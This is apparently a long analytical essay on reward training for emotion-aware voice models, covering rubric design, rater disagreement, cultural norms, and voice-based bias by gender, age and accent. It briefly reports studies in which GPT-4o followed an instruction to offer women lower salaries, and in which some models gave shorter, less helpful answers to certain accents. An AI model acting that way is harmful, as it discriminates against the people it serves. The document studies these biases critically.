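The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the best score in the group and passes one half when that score is 3 out of 5. The variance of scores from 1 to 5 is at most 4. Scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 reach that maximum, so GRPO gets almost its full weight if the gate is close to 1. Scores of 4, 4, 4 and 3 have a variance of only 0.19, and GRPO's weight drops below 4%. The examples always keep at least 20% of the weight.

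Gemini 2.5 Pro also scores VStyle, so the gains in the table may partly reflect that model's biases. But a blind comparison by human raters supports them. Three people rated each of 80 items, and WavAlign's version of VITA-Audio beat the original on naturalness in 66% of cases and lost in 20%.

The weak result for GRPO on all tokens may be partly due to the settings. Chen and colleagues used groups of four replies and a KL penalty of 0.01, while Yang and colleagues' more successful run with Kimi-Audio used groups of eight and a penalty of 0.2.

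DPO on speech tokens can also work. Arora and colleagues used it to improve both audio quality and intelligibility. The preferred and rejected replies in each pair had the same words, and each set of pairs targeted one quality of the sound. A score for a whole reply mixes the effects of words and voice, so the model can't learn from it which speech tokens to change. Chen and colleagues say their conclusions might differ with a better judge of audio.

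## Who decides what is appropriate

A better judge of audio would still need a standard to judge by. The model that Yang and colleagues trained learned to answer the angry resident with sympathy because a few people had written that such a reply deserves a 5. If someone else had written a different standard, GRPO would have reinforced that one in the same way.

### How the rubric reached the model

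The team's expert annotators wrote the rubric. GPT-4.1, a text model from OpenAI, applied it to about 320,000 replies, and the reward model was trained to reproduce the scores. GPT-4.1 also wrote the test sentences, judged which of them called for two different replies, and wrote the example replies for supervised training. Its preferences about conversation therefore affected both the examples the voice model copied and the scores later used to train it. The process is not entirely circular, because outside listeners who knew nothing of the rubric gave 4.92 out of 5 to the replies GPT-4.1 wrote when given the speaker's style.

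The rubric asks for an agent that is "friendly, helpful, and considerate, with high EQ", where EQ means emotional intelligence. It tells the judge to consider the voice of the reply as well as the words, and adds rules on emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. There are five levels:

| Score | Name | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect (Enhanced) | The reply picks up the speaker's cue and adds something that suits it | Thanks for a sincere compliment |
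| 4 | Excellent (No Enhancement) | The content suits the speaker but the voice adds nothing | A neutral voice answering a woman who asks about cancer screening |
| 3 | Average | The reply takes account of the cue but isn't properly personal, though it doesn't jar | Awkward praise |
| 2 | Poor | The reply handles the cue badly | Slang for an elderly user |
| 1 | Very Poor | The reply gets the cue backwards or condescends | Thanks for a sarcastic compliment |

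The difference between a 4 and a 5 is whether the voice improves the user's experience. One example of a 4 is a neutral answer to a neutral question, so a competent, even-toned assistant misses the top score on ordinary requests. A flat reply to a sad question gets a 2, even if the user would prefer a plain answer. These are choices about how a good conversation partner behaves, and a bank or a library might reasonably make different ones.

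### Whether agreement with people is enough

The judge's scores correlate with human scores at between 0.72 and 0.78, depending on whether the judge knows the speaker's true style. It is tempting to conclude that the reward captures what is appropriate, but that argument needs four premises:

1. The judge's scores agree with the experts' scores.
2. The reward model reproduces the judge's scores.
3. The experts' scores match what users would think of the replies.
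4. If users think a reply fits, it is appropriate.

The correlations support the claim that the judge agrees with the experts. But the experts were not an independent check on the rubric, because the same group wrote it, did practice rounds to align their reading of it, and then supplied the scores. The agreement shows that GPT-4.1 can apply the rubric roughly as the group meant it. This is necessary for training, but GPT-4.1 might have done equally well with a rubric that nobody outside the group liked.

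The team's method of combining scores also hid disagreement. Three experts scored each reply, and the majority's score became the final one. If two experts give a 5 and the third gives a 1, the final score is 5, just as if all three had agreed. If they give 5, 3 and 1, the reply drops out of the sample. This method is sensible when there is a right answer and annotators sometimes make mistakes. But if the experts differ because they want different things from a voice assistant, the final scores don't show that.

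The reward model copies the experts' scores with some error, which more data can reduce. The claim that whatever users find fitting is appropriate is harder to defend. A caller may enjoy hearing that a risky investment sounds exciting, and a listening test in which people rate only how naturally two clips fit together would not detect the problem. Yang and colleagues collected some evidence on whether the experts' scores match what users would think.

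### Why outside listeners were more lenient

The table compares the experts' scores with those of the outside listeners, who judged replies from several of the same systems. For "Fitting replies", GPT-4.1 wrote a reply to suit the speaker's true style and an expressive synthesiser read it aloud. "Existing models" is the average for GPT-4o's voice mode and two open voice models, Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice.

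| Cue | Fitting replies: experts | Fitting replies: listeners | Existing models: experts | Existing models: listeners | Existing models: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4.38 | 4.75 | 2.62 | 3.25 | 2.73 |
| Emotion | 4.65 | 4.89 | 2.54 | 3.77 | 3.63 |
| Gender | 4.51 | 4.92 | 3.57 | 3.42 | 2.95 |
| Sarcasm | 4.34 | 4.81 | 2.47 | 3.00 | 2.82 |

The experts scored 200 prompts for each cue and the listeners only 30, so small gaps between their scores mean little. The listeners also scored the fitting replies 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the experts did, so some of the difference is general generosity. On sarcasm, they raised the existing models' scores by about as much as those of the fitting replies. On gender, they scored the existing models slightly lower than the experts did. The large difference is on emotion, where they scored the existing models 1.2 points higher than the experts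 did but the fitting replies only 0.2 higher.

Yang and colleagues attribute the leniency to the listeners' lack of training in recognising fine shades of emotion. The listeners might take a slightly sad voice for a neutral one and so give an ordinary reply a high score. This fits the pattern in the table fairly well, since most people can tell a child from an adult, but fear and disgust are much harder to identify in a few seconds of synthetic speech.

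The other possibility is that the listeners noticed the emotion and didn't mind a reply that ignored it. In that case the experts' standard differs from the users', and training toward it gives people more emotional acknowledgement than they want. The judge's scores offer some support for this. The judge was given the speaker's true emotion and the rubric, and it still scored the existing models on emotion much as the listeners did. The experts must have been reacting to something that was in neither the label nor the rubric. It may have been the sound of the replies, which the judge received only as a description.

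An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling a new group of listeners what each speaker felt and asking them for scores. If the scores fell to the experts' level, the first group had missed the emotion. If they stayed high, listeners have a more relaxed standard than the experts. Neither group would include the person who spoke, however. An angry caller knows that they are angry and may be less forgiving than a stranger who hears the recording.

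*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) shows that such gaps also occur outside speech. The study compared experts, crowdworkers and language models as judges of empathy in several collections of conversations. Wherever the experts substantially agreed with one another, the models' judgments were closer to theirs than the crowdworkers' were. The experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about subjective qualities.

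The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a cheap substitute for experts. But the comparison treats expert judgement as the reference, so it counts crowdworkers as unreliable if they want something else from a sympathetic listener. If users resemble the crowdworkers, a language model that copies experts well may be a poor guide to what users want. The weaker agreement on subjective qualities also matters for voice models, because whether a tone is comforting or cloying is one of the more subjective things to rate.

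### Other sources of a standard

A developer could use real conversations as the standard instead of writing a rubric. Arora and colleagues rewarded replies whose vocal emotion resembled that of replies in recorded phone calls. This standard depends on who happened to answer, and callers may not want the same reactions from a machine as from a person.

Another option is to ask people with relevant training. Wang and colleagues had psychology-trained annotators revise EchoEval's notes on what each speaker needed. The notes cover what the remark means in context, the speaker's underlying need and most urgent demand, suitable and unsuitable strategies, and styles to avoid, such as solving the problem too early.

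A model that recommends a strategy the annotators marked as unsuitable in these notes can get at most 6 out of 10 for its reasoning, however good the rest is. This limit is reasonable if the annotators are right about the speaker. In the example of the neighbour's building site, EchoChat planned to offer sympathy first and practical advice only if the user wanted it. But someone who has already complained to three friends may just want to know which office enforces the noise rules.

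People trained in psychology also bring their own idea of a conversation. EchoChat's support strategies draw on earlier work that includes PsyQA, a Chinese collection of written mental-health counselling. The model can reply in a comforting, calm or excited voice. These might be enough for a counsellor, but most people don't use a voice assistant for counselling.

The names of some reward models suggest that developers have also collected users' preferences, but two of the best-known datasets were built differently. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *WavReward*, describe a reward model and the 30,000 scored spoken exchanges that the team built to train and test it. GPT-4 wrote three replies to each user:

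- a relevant reply in the right style, which gets a 5;
- an equally good reply in a deliberately wrong style, which gets a 3;
- an irrelevant reply, which gets a 1.

Speech synthesisers read the text aloud, and five human experts then checked the material and adjusted the scores where they thought necessary. Their decisions were final, but they started from scores that GPT-4's instructions had already set.

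The two scales can give the same reply different scores. Suppose a model speaks kind, sensible words to a grieving person in a cheerful voice. Under Ji and colleagues' recipe, this is good content in the wrong style, so its score starts at 3. Yang and colleagues' rubric lists a cheerful response to a sad user as an example of a 1. Training would treat the mistake as moderate under the first scale and as the worst possible under the second, although both teams wanted a model that responds well to emotion.

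The reward model reproduced the assigned scores with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni, the model it started from. On 120 real conversations between people and voice models, its accuracy was 80%. It did worse on conversations where the suitable style was implicit than on most others. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on what counts as a reasonable emotional response.

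Lu and colleagues also fixed their preferences in advance, ranking human speech above synthetic speech and loose phrasing above stiff phrasing. Three annotators then checked each of 75 pairs and agreed with the labels 83.5% of the time. That figure is probably too high for the dataset as a whole, because the sample included 15 pairs chosen for being ones the reward model had got wrong, on which agreement was 93.3%. On the 20 pairs drawn at random, agreement was 76.7%, with a standard error of 9.5 points, where guessing would give 50%. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the reward model as a substitute for human judgement, particularly when using it to train other models.

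In all these projects, third parties scored the replies, and the person who spoke or would have to live with the reply had no say. Asking users directly would fix this, but a rating given right after a reply measures how pleased they were at that moment, which may not match how much the reply helped them.

### A restrained caller in two cultures

Some disagreement among raters follows patterns and isn't just noise. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes the feelings people have from those they would like to have, which she calls ideal affect. In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (2006), Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung found that European Americans valued excited, energetic states more than Hong Kong Chinese participants did, while the Hong Kong participants valued calm more. If a rubric gives its top mark for sharing a happy user's joy but doesn't specify how exuberant the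 reply should be, an annotator in Chicago may apply it differently from one in Hong Kong.

Sympathy also varies by culture. Birgit Koopmann-Holm and Tsai compared American and German sympathy cards in *Focusing on the Negative* (2014). The American cards contained less about pain and loss and more positive content. Americans were also less comfortable than Germans with dwelling on the negative when asked to imagine that an acquaintance's father had died.

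Now suppose that a caller says in a level, controlled voice, "My father died in March, and his phone contract is still running." The voice model could reply in three ways:

- brightly, with a remark about the wonderful memories the caller must have;
- in a subdued voice, with a few words about the loss;
- in an even voice, with an offer to close the contract today.

Under Yang and colleagues' rubric, the scores depend on how the emotion classifier labels the caller's restraint. The table applies the rubric's examples literally:

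| Reply | If the label is "sad" | If the label is "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, with good memories | 1 | 3 |
| Subdued, with words about the loss | 5 | 3 |
| Even, with an offer to close the contract | 2 | 4 |

The best reply depends on the label. GPT-4.1 is also given the transcript, so the mention of a death would probably lead it to favour the subdued reply even if the label was "neutral". But the judge would then be taking a shortcut based on the words and ignoring the information in the voice. The caller may be keeping their composure because they want to get through the call without talking about their father.

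The rubric gives the same scores whether the caller is in Ohio or Bavaria. Going by the sympathy cards, an American might take the remark about good memories as ordinary kindness, while a German might feel that a stranger was hurrying past the death. But the cards are evidence about words, and few people in either country would want to hear those words in a bright voice. So a shared standard can probably rule out the cheerful delivery. There is much less reason to let it decide how long the reply should talk about the loss, or whether the reply should mention the loss at all.

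The cultural evidence also has limits. The studies asked people about their ideals and about sympathy from other people, not from a phone company's voice assistant. They also compare group averages, and many Germans would like to hear about good memories. Replacing a single global rubric with one for each country would suit the average caller in each country but still misjudge many others.

### One shared standard or user-set preferences

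A reward that averages over users can train a model to regularly give a large minority replies they dislike. Suppose that 60% of callers who sound upset want the model to acknowledge it and 40% want it to get on with the task, and that each caller would give the reply they want a 5 and the other a 2. The average score is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 for acknowledgement and 3.2 for the plain reply. GRPO keeps making the higher-scoring reply more probable rather than matching the 60/40 split. Only the KL penalty holds it back, so eventually almost all of these callers get acknowledgement, including most of the 40% who would score it 2. If the model knew each caller's preference, it could give all of them the reply they would score 5.

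Existing reward models could probably accommodate such preferences. Lu and colleagues' reward model already takes a written instruction, which determines whether it scores the sound of a dialogue or how colloquial it is. The instruction could also describe what a user wants. Yang and colleagues' reward model reads the rubric along with the recordings, but it was trained on only one rubric, so changing the text might not change its scores much. It would need training data scored under several rubrics. GPT-4.1 could produce those scores for the same 320,000 replies, using their existing transcripts, labels and descriptions of tone. The voice model would also need to know the user's preference, in training and in each conversation.

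Besides improving scores, a user setting lets people say what they want, so the model doesn't have to guess their culture from their voice. It also makes the choice visible, whereas a rubric in a paper's appendix shapes millions of conversations without the people in them knowing. Google's option for adapting to the user's tone is a switch for developers, so callers can't tell from the product whether it is on.

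But many people never open a settings menu, and someone who rings a bank for the first time has no settings there. People also choose settings before they know every situation in which they'll apply, so someone who asks for a brisk assistant in January may feel differently after a death in March. Some preferences are also bad for the person who holds them. For example, a child who tries to buy alcohol shouldn't be able to switch off the caution the rubric requires.

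The choice is therefore better made separately for each kind of reply. A common standard makes the most sense for replies that nearly everybody would rate the same way. Experts gave the deliberately spoiled replies an average of 1.27, and both experts and outside listeners gave the fitting ones well over 4, so a developer could safely use one rubric to keep a model from mocking sad speakers or thanking sarcastic ones. The groups disagreed most about ordinary replies to emotional speakers, so letting users choose how much feeling the model acknowledges, and how expressively, would help most there. People who never choose would still need a default. For ordinary requests, the even-toned reply that the rubric marks down to a 4 is a reasonable candidate, since adding warmth when someone asks for it is easier than finding out that they would have preferred less.

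## Tailoring replies to age, gender and accent

A caller's mood may change during a call, but their age, gender and accent won't. Yang and colleagues treat mood, age and gender as cues that a good reply should reflect, but not accent. Adapting to a mood involves different reasoning from adapting to a trait, though. A model that softens its voice for an upset caller is responding to something the caller is expressing now, and the caller can correct a wrong guess by saying that they're fine. If the model suggests leggings because the caller sounds like a woman, it is relying on a generalisation about women, and she may never learn that a man who asked the same question got a different list.

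Adapting to a trait is useful when the trait changes the right answer. Children generally can't open a brokerage account by themselves, so a good reply to a child who wants to buy stocks will suggest involving a parent. Adaptation becomes stereotyping when a reply attributes a group's supposed tastes, abilities or plans to an individual. A list of gym clothes for a woman can do both if it includes a sports bra, which many women want, but leaves out shorts because of a guess about her taste.

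### What current training rewards

Under Yang and colleagues' rubric, the agent should know the user's gender and personalise its replies, for instance by suggesting different swimwear to men and women. Offering a woman a masculine perfume counts as very awkward. A male-specific recommendation to a woman, or a female-specific one to a man, gets a 1, the lowest score. For age, using trendy slang with a young user is an example of a 5, and using slang with an elderly user is an example of a 2. Language too complex for a child gets a 1.

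Some of these rules had little effect on the training. The benchmark labels age only as "adult" or "child", so no pair tests how a model speaks to a pensioner or a student. The team also chose narrower requests for age than for gender. For age, they asked an LLM for children's requests that need an adult's permission or qualifications. For gender, they asked for requests where the assistant must find out the user's gender to avoid an inappropriate reply, on subjects such as religious customs, health, fashion and grooming.

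GRPO helped most on gender, which is also the cue on which the automatic judge agrees least with people. When the judge is given the speaker's true age or gender, its scores correlate with the experts' at 0.86 for age and 0.70 for gender. On gender, the experts scored the best tailored replies 0.9 points above those of existing voice models, while the judge scored them 1.8 points above. On age, the two gaps were almost equal, at about 1.8 and 1.7. The model's incentive to take account of gender is therefore about twice as strong as it would be if the experts' scores were the reward.

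In *OSUM-EChat*, Geng, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe training the open voice model of that name. They used DeepSeek, a text model, to write most of the material for about 200,000 training conversations. For the gender data, they asked it for questions that would draw clearly different responses from men and women. Their instructions for the answers included the rule "Responses should differ for males and females", with a matching rule for children, adults and the elderly.

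The scoring also penalizes replies that would suit any speaker, even if they are otherwise good. GPT-4o, as judge, gives a reply 1 out of 5 if it ignores the user's gender. It must give a 1 or a 0 to a reply that shows no awareness of the user's age, however reasonable the reply is.

In one sample published by Geng and colleagues, a woman asks what type of exercise would keep her in shape, and the reply recommends a flowy dress and a wide-brimmed hat to look elegant in pictures. Somebody probably paired the reply with the wrong question when preparing the figure. But the scoring instructions for gender don't cover whether the reply answers the question, so this one could still score well.

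Human raters gave Doubao, ByteDance's commercial voice assistant, 78 out of 100 on emotion but 39 on gender, compared with 72 and 66 for OSUM-EChat. Geng and colleagues conclude that commercial systems can't perceive traits such as gender. But a product that recognised the user's gender and deliberately ignored it would also score low, so the result doesn't establish that Doubao can't perceive gender.

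### Why the training never rewards equal treatment

Yang and colleagues' relevance filter keeps only sentences that an LLM would answer differently for the two speakers, so the training never rewards giving both speakers the same answer.

Suppose a speaker's gender matters to one request in 20 in ordinary use, but training contains only requests where it matters. A model that tailors every reply to gender would then earn the same reward as one that does so only when gender matters. In ordinary use, the model that always tailors would do so needlessly in 19 replies out of 20. The KL penalty discourages this a little, but the reward doesn't.

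The filter also tests whether an LLM *would* answer the two speakers differently, not whether it should. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports two large audits of four language models that gave advice on negotiating a job offer. The models recommended higher salaries to men than to otherwise equivalent women. They prioritized flexibility, caregiving and well-being for women, and pay and promotion for men. An LLM with this bias would give men and women different replies to "What salary should I ask for?", so the question would pass the filter as relevant to gender. Salary isn't on Yang and colleagues' list of gender-related subjects, so this probably didn't happen in their data. But a team that used the same filter with a longer list could build the bias into its training without noticing.

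A developer could correct for this by adding requests for which the voice should make no difference. The judge can score each reply twice, once with each gender label, and the reward can be the lower of the two scores. A reply that would get a 5 for a man and a 1 for a woman then has a reward of 1 and loses to a reply that would get a 4 for either. Someone would still have to decide which requests belong in this set, and a judge that is biased about salaries could give biased advice a high score under both labels.

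### How models already treat different voices

Audio models change their answers with the speaker's voice even without this kind of training. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on recordings of 91 actors speaking the same 12 neutral sentences. The models had to suggest hobbies for the speaker, describe them as a shopper, write them a story, cast them in a show and assess them as a job candidate. The paper treats any reliable difference between the answers for men and women as bias, whereas Yang and colleagues reward differences of this kind. Hung-yi Lee of National Taiwan University is a co-author of both papers.

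For two groups, their measure comes down to this:

score = 100 × ½ × sum over all answers of | share among women − share among men |

Suppose a model suggests cooking to 50% of women and 20% of men, hiking to 20% of women and 50% of men, and reading to 30% of each. The differences are 30, 30 and 0 points. The score is half their sum, 30, which is the percentage of suggestions to one group that would have to change to match the other group's. The table gives the average over the 12 models. The accent column comes from a separate set of 406 people, who have six first languages among them and all read the same English paragraph.

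| Task | Gender | Accent |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Write a story | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Describe a shopper | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Cast an actor | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Assess a job candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The highest score was 46, for the hobbies that a model called DeSTA suggested to men and women. It suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. By the formula, the two groups' suggestions overlap by a little over half, though the paper describes distributions this far apart as barely overlapping.

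The accent scores look about as large as the gender scores, but they are less certain. Even a fair model would score above zero, because small samples of speakers differ by chance, and this effect is larger with six accent groups than with two gender groups. On the job task, only one of the 12 models showed a statistically significant difference in how it treated accents. The models also had to describe a stranger after one neutral sentence, which encourages guessing. In a real conversation they would have more information.

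The low scores on the job task aren't strong evidence of fairness either, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can't show a difference. Most models rated everyone moderately competent and recommended average pay.

A model can also look fair on one kind of test and biased on another. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a test of social bias in spoken question answering, Qwen2-Audio's bias scores barely changed with the speaker's gender or accent, while LLaMA-Omni's shifted. But when Lin and colleagues asked models for stories in VIBE, Qwen2-Audio had the largest gender difference of all 12, with a score of 38.

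### Accent and the quality of the answer

For accent, the bigger worry is that some people may get worse answers. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, used voice cloning to produce the same 40 questions in six English accents, each in a male and a female voice, with and without hesitations. Three speech models answered all 960 recordings, and an LLM judge rated the 2,880 answers from their text alone.

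Across all three models, the judge's helpfulness scores didn't differ significantly by accent. But when the judge had to choose between two answers to the same question, answers to Eastern European voices lost 192 comparisons and won 142, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.007). The p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the team tested the accent that had done worst out of six.

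Human ratings support the pattern. Eighteen people chose the most and least helpful of four answers without knowing anything about the speakers, and the team used their choices to estimate each accent's share of preference. Equal treatment would give each of the six accents about 0.17. Eastern European voices got 0.11, Chinese voices 0.13, US voices 0.20 and Indian voices 0.25.

The low-rated answers were mostly generic and about half as long as the good ones, with a median of 269 characters compared with 517. They weren't rude, and the judge found both answers equally respectful in 88% of comparisons. Nearly all the low-rated answers came from the two weaker models. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest of the three, gave only four.

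These differences didn't depend on the models being able to name the accent. When asked directly, they were right 19% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and they called nearly everyone American. Mishearing doesn't explain the results well either. One of the two weaker models transcribed Eastern European voices at least as accurately as the others. The other model made by far the most errors on Indian voices, which got the answers people liked best.

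The main weakness is that each accent had only one male and one female voice, so the results could reflect those particular people or quirks of the cloning. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) found that one of the same weaker models gave more relevant answers to Eastern European women (0.77) than to Eastern European men (0.65), whereas Eastern European women got the least helpful answers in Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues' results, which average over three models. Both experiments found Qwen3-Omni the most stable, so the problem may shrink as models improve, but finding out which groups get worse answers will take many more voices per accent.

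### Testing the case for tailoring

Tailoring a reply to a trait is justified only if the model can detect the trait from the voice, the trait changes what the best answer is, mistakes do little harm, and the speaker would agree to the use of the trait if they knew about it. The table applies these four conditions to five cases.

| Case | Audible? | Changes the answer? | Mistakes cheap? | Speaker would agree? |
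|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child asks how to buy stocks | Often | Yes | Only if the reply hedges | Probably, unless the model misjudges an adult |
| Someone asks for gym clothes | Usually | Partly | Mostly | Many would |
| Someone asks what salary to request | Usually | No | No | No |
| Someone asks for cervical screening | Not the relevant trait | The words settle it | No | No |
| An accent leads the model to use simpler speech | The accent, but not the person's understanding | Rarely | No | Only if they asked for it |

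A detector that correctly classifies 90% of children and 90% of adults can still be wrong about most of the callers it flags as children. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 callers are children. The detector flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 adults, so only 45 of the 140 flagged callers, about 32%, are children.

| Callers who are children | Detector accuracy | Flagged callers who are children |
|---|---|---|
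| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 32% |
| 5% | 99% | 84% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% |

If 5% of speakers are children, the detector has to be more than 95% accurate before most of the people it flags are children. OSUM-EChat identified the speaker's age group correctly about 84% of the time on a standard test, though that test didn't specifically measure how well it tells children from adults. Very few children ask about stocks, so the last row may be the most realistic for this request.

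The first row matches Yang and colleagues' training data, where half of the voices in the contrastive pairs for age are children's. Training on such pairs doesn't teach a model that children are rare among callers. If the model acts on a slightly childlike voice as readily as it did in training, most of the people it treats as children will be adults.

The mistakes also affect the same people repeatedly, since an adult with a high, light voice will sound young on every call. Adults with foreign accents may be mistaken for children too, because the team cloned the child voices from recordings of children who aren't native English speakers. If the adult voices came mostly from native speakers, the model could partly learn to treat a foreign accent as a sign of childhood. Testing the trained model on adults with foreign accents would show whether it did.

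The wording of the reply can make these mistakes less harmful. In Yang and colleagues' example, the model tells the child that they "might be under 18", mentions that a parent may need to open the account, and offers to explain how that works. An adult mistaken for a child would lose a few seconds hearing this, which is much less harmful than being refused. Telling everyone that only adults can open an account alone is even simpler because it requires no detector. When a mistake could do serious harm, as with buying alcohol, an age check for all customers is safer than a guess from the voice.

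**Gym clothes.** Detecting gender is less of a problem, since about half of callers are women and the models are often accurate. OSUM-EChat was right about 99% of the time on a standard test. There is also a practical reason to tailor spoken replies, since a written reply can list everything but a long list is tedious to listen to.

Yang and colleagues' example replies suggest sports bras and leggings to the woman, and T-shirts and shorts to the man. The sports bra is a sensible addition, but the other differences are guesses about taste. A model could offer T-shirts, shorts and leggings to both and ask whether they also need a sports bra. That question takes about two seconds and also helps a trans woman with a low voice or a man shopping for his wife.

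Even a model with high accuracy on a standard test may judge a speaker's gender by the words rather than the voice when the two conflict. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, had male and female synthetic voices read passages about subjects that people associate with men, with women or with neither. They then asked five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-Audio, for the speaker's gender. The worst model was wrong 2% of the time when the subject matched the voice and 90% of the time when they clashed.

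Every model relied to some degree on the subject being discussed. One step towards a more feminine subject multiplied the odds that a model answered "female" by 1.7 to 24, depending on the model. That would raise a probability of 50% to between 63% and 96%. Liu and colleagues chose the most stereotyped passages they had, so ordinary conversation should cause fewer mistakes. But most mistakes will affect people who don't fit the stereotype, such as a man who talks about working in a nursery.

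Contrastive training should make a model better at detecting gender from the voice, but the model may also learn to rely more on gender when making recommendations.

When a user asks for salary advice aloud, the model can usually hear their gender, but gender doesn't change what the job is worth. A woman who negotiates hard might get a worse reaction than a man would, which could justify a warning if she asks about it. Suggesting a lower salary, however, would cost her money, and she couldn't notice because she hears only her own advice. A typed question about salary doesn't have to reveal the user's gender, but a spoken one usually does. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) gives this as a reason why bias may be harder to avoid in speech than in text.

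**Cervical screening.** Screening is for people who have a cervix, and a voice doesn't reveal whether someone does. A caller who sounds male and asks for screening may be a trans man, a woman with a low voice or a husband booking for his wife. The request makes clear what the caller needs. Yang and colleagues' reasonableness filter removed requests for screening in male voices, so the model gets no training on this situation, and the rubric would give little guidance if it did. Under a literal reading of the rubric's ban on female-specific recommendations to men, a straightforward, correct answer would score 1. If a model acts on that rule and questions the request, the caller may give up on an important appointment.

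**Simpler speech for an accent.** An accent shows where someone learned to speak, which is weak evidence of how well they understand English. Many people with strong foreign accents have worked in English for decades. If a model gives them shorter, simpler answers, they may miss details they need, and they can't tell that other callers heard more. Signs of difficulty are much better evidence, such as a caller asking the model to repeat something or answering a different question from the one it asked. These signs are closer to states than traits, because they concern this conversation and can change during it.

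### Rules on inferring traits and emotions from a voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for the model behind an earlier ChatGPT voice mode, distinguishes between traits that can't be inferred from a recording and traits that plausibly can. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to infer the first kind, which include a speaker's intelligence, race, occupation and gender identity. The second kind include accent and nationality, and the model could answer questions about these with a hedge, for instance that the speaker sounds British.

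These rules cover what the model tells people about a speaker, but they don't stop it from using the same information in its decisions. *The Model Hears You* (2025) tested GPT-4o as a hiring agent told to offer men at least $80,000 and women at least $50,000. GPT-4o heard only a spoken introduction and had to answer with a number. Judged by those numbers, it identified the speaker's gender correctly 97.7% of the time, and it followed an openly discriminatory instruction. In a second test, where it suggested occupations, carpenters made up 75% of the carpenter and housekeeper suggestions for men and about 70% for women, a small difference.

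The paper recommends the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that each part of a system should have access only to what it needs. For salary advice, this could mean giving the model a transcript instead of the recording. The model then couldn't suggest a lower salary to a woman because of her voice, although a name or another clue in the words could still bias it.

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems that infer emotions or personal traits from biometric data, which can include a voice. Article 5 bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans using biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. These bans have applied since February 2025. Age and gender aren't on the list, so Article 5 doesn't rule out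 recommending different gym clothes to men and women. A system that inferred a caller's race from their accent would be much more likely to be banned, as would a school's voice tutor that inferred pupils' emotions.

Annex III lists other emotion recognition, and the sorting of people by sensitive or protected characteristics, as high-risk uses. These uses are legal, but providers must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed these requirements for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 50 separately requires organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it. Under the original Act, that duty was to start in August 2026.

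It is less clear when a voice model counts as such a system, because the Act's definitions depend on the system's purpose. OSUM-EChat clearly infers the speaker's emotion, age and gender, since it writes them down before it replies. A model trained with Yang and colleagues' method goes straight from the recording to the reply without producing labels. Its purpose is to hold a conversation, but it was trained with rewards for responding to the speaker's emotion and gender. If regulators looked only for explicit labels, developers could avoid the rules by removing the labels, even if the model still treated callers differently.

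## Sharing a speaker's emotion or trying to change it

A caller's accent stays the same whatever a voice model says to them, but their mood may not. A reply can feed someone's anger or calm it, so a developer who rewards replies to emotional speech also has to decide what effect the replies should have. Take the angry resident who hears that the city is building a mall near their house. The model could respond in three ways:

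- Mirroring means replying with the emotion the speaker shows, such as an indignant "They're doing what?"
- Regulating means replying so as to change the emotion. The model might say in a slow, steady voice that plans like this often change after a public consultation.
- Acknowledging means showing that the model has noticed the emotion, without sharing it or trying to change it. "You sound angry about this. What worries you most?" in an even voice would do that.

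One reply can both share a speaker's emotion and try to change it. In the example of the neighbour's building site, EchoChat's reasoning trace suggests that the user would prefer someone to "mirror the frustration" before offering solutions. The reply does this by calling the situation infuriating, but the trace specifies a comforting voice, which is meant to soothe the user.

Ursula Hess and Agneta Fischer argue in *Emotional Mimicry as Social Regulation* (2013) that people don't automatically copy whatever emotion they see. They mimic others mostly when they feel or want a connection with them, so they readily return a smile but seldom mimic anger directed at them. If a resident is angry about the council's plans and an assistant sounds angry about them too, the resident may take it as being on their side. If a caller is angry with the company that runs the assistant, the same voice would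 sound like the start of a quarrel.

*Interpersonal Emotion Regulation* (Zaki and Williams, 2013) distinguishes between regulating someone else's emotion and turning to other people to regulate one's own. Talking can help because the listener is supportive, but it can also help regardless of what the listener says, because putting a feeling into words makes it clearer. A caller who is venting may already be calming themselves down, and an assistant that rushes to soothe them could get in the way.

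Bernard Rimé argues in *Emotion Elicits the Social Sharing of Emotion* (2009) that sympathy and understanding bring people closer and give temporary relief, but that lasting recovery depends more on rethinking what happened. A rating collected right after a reply could therefore miss whether the speaker recovers.

### What current training asks for

Voice-model projects seldom state a general rule for when a model should mirror a speaker's emotion. The table shows the responses three of them aim for, based on their scoring rules, instructions and published examples.

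| Speaker | Yang and colleagues | Dindar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or excited | Share the joy | Cheerful or lively voice that matches the speaker's energy | Excited voice |
| Sad | Be "sad and empathic", or offer comfort | Warm, gentle and reassuring voice | Comforting voice |
| Angry | Empathetic voice and a question | Calm, firm and controlled voice | Comforting voice, with words that share the annoyance |
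| Anxious or afraid | Don't treat the speaker as sad | Soft, soothing and steady voice | Comforting voice, in an example where fear turns into relief |

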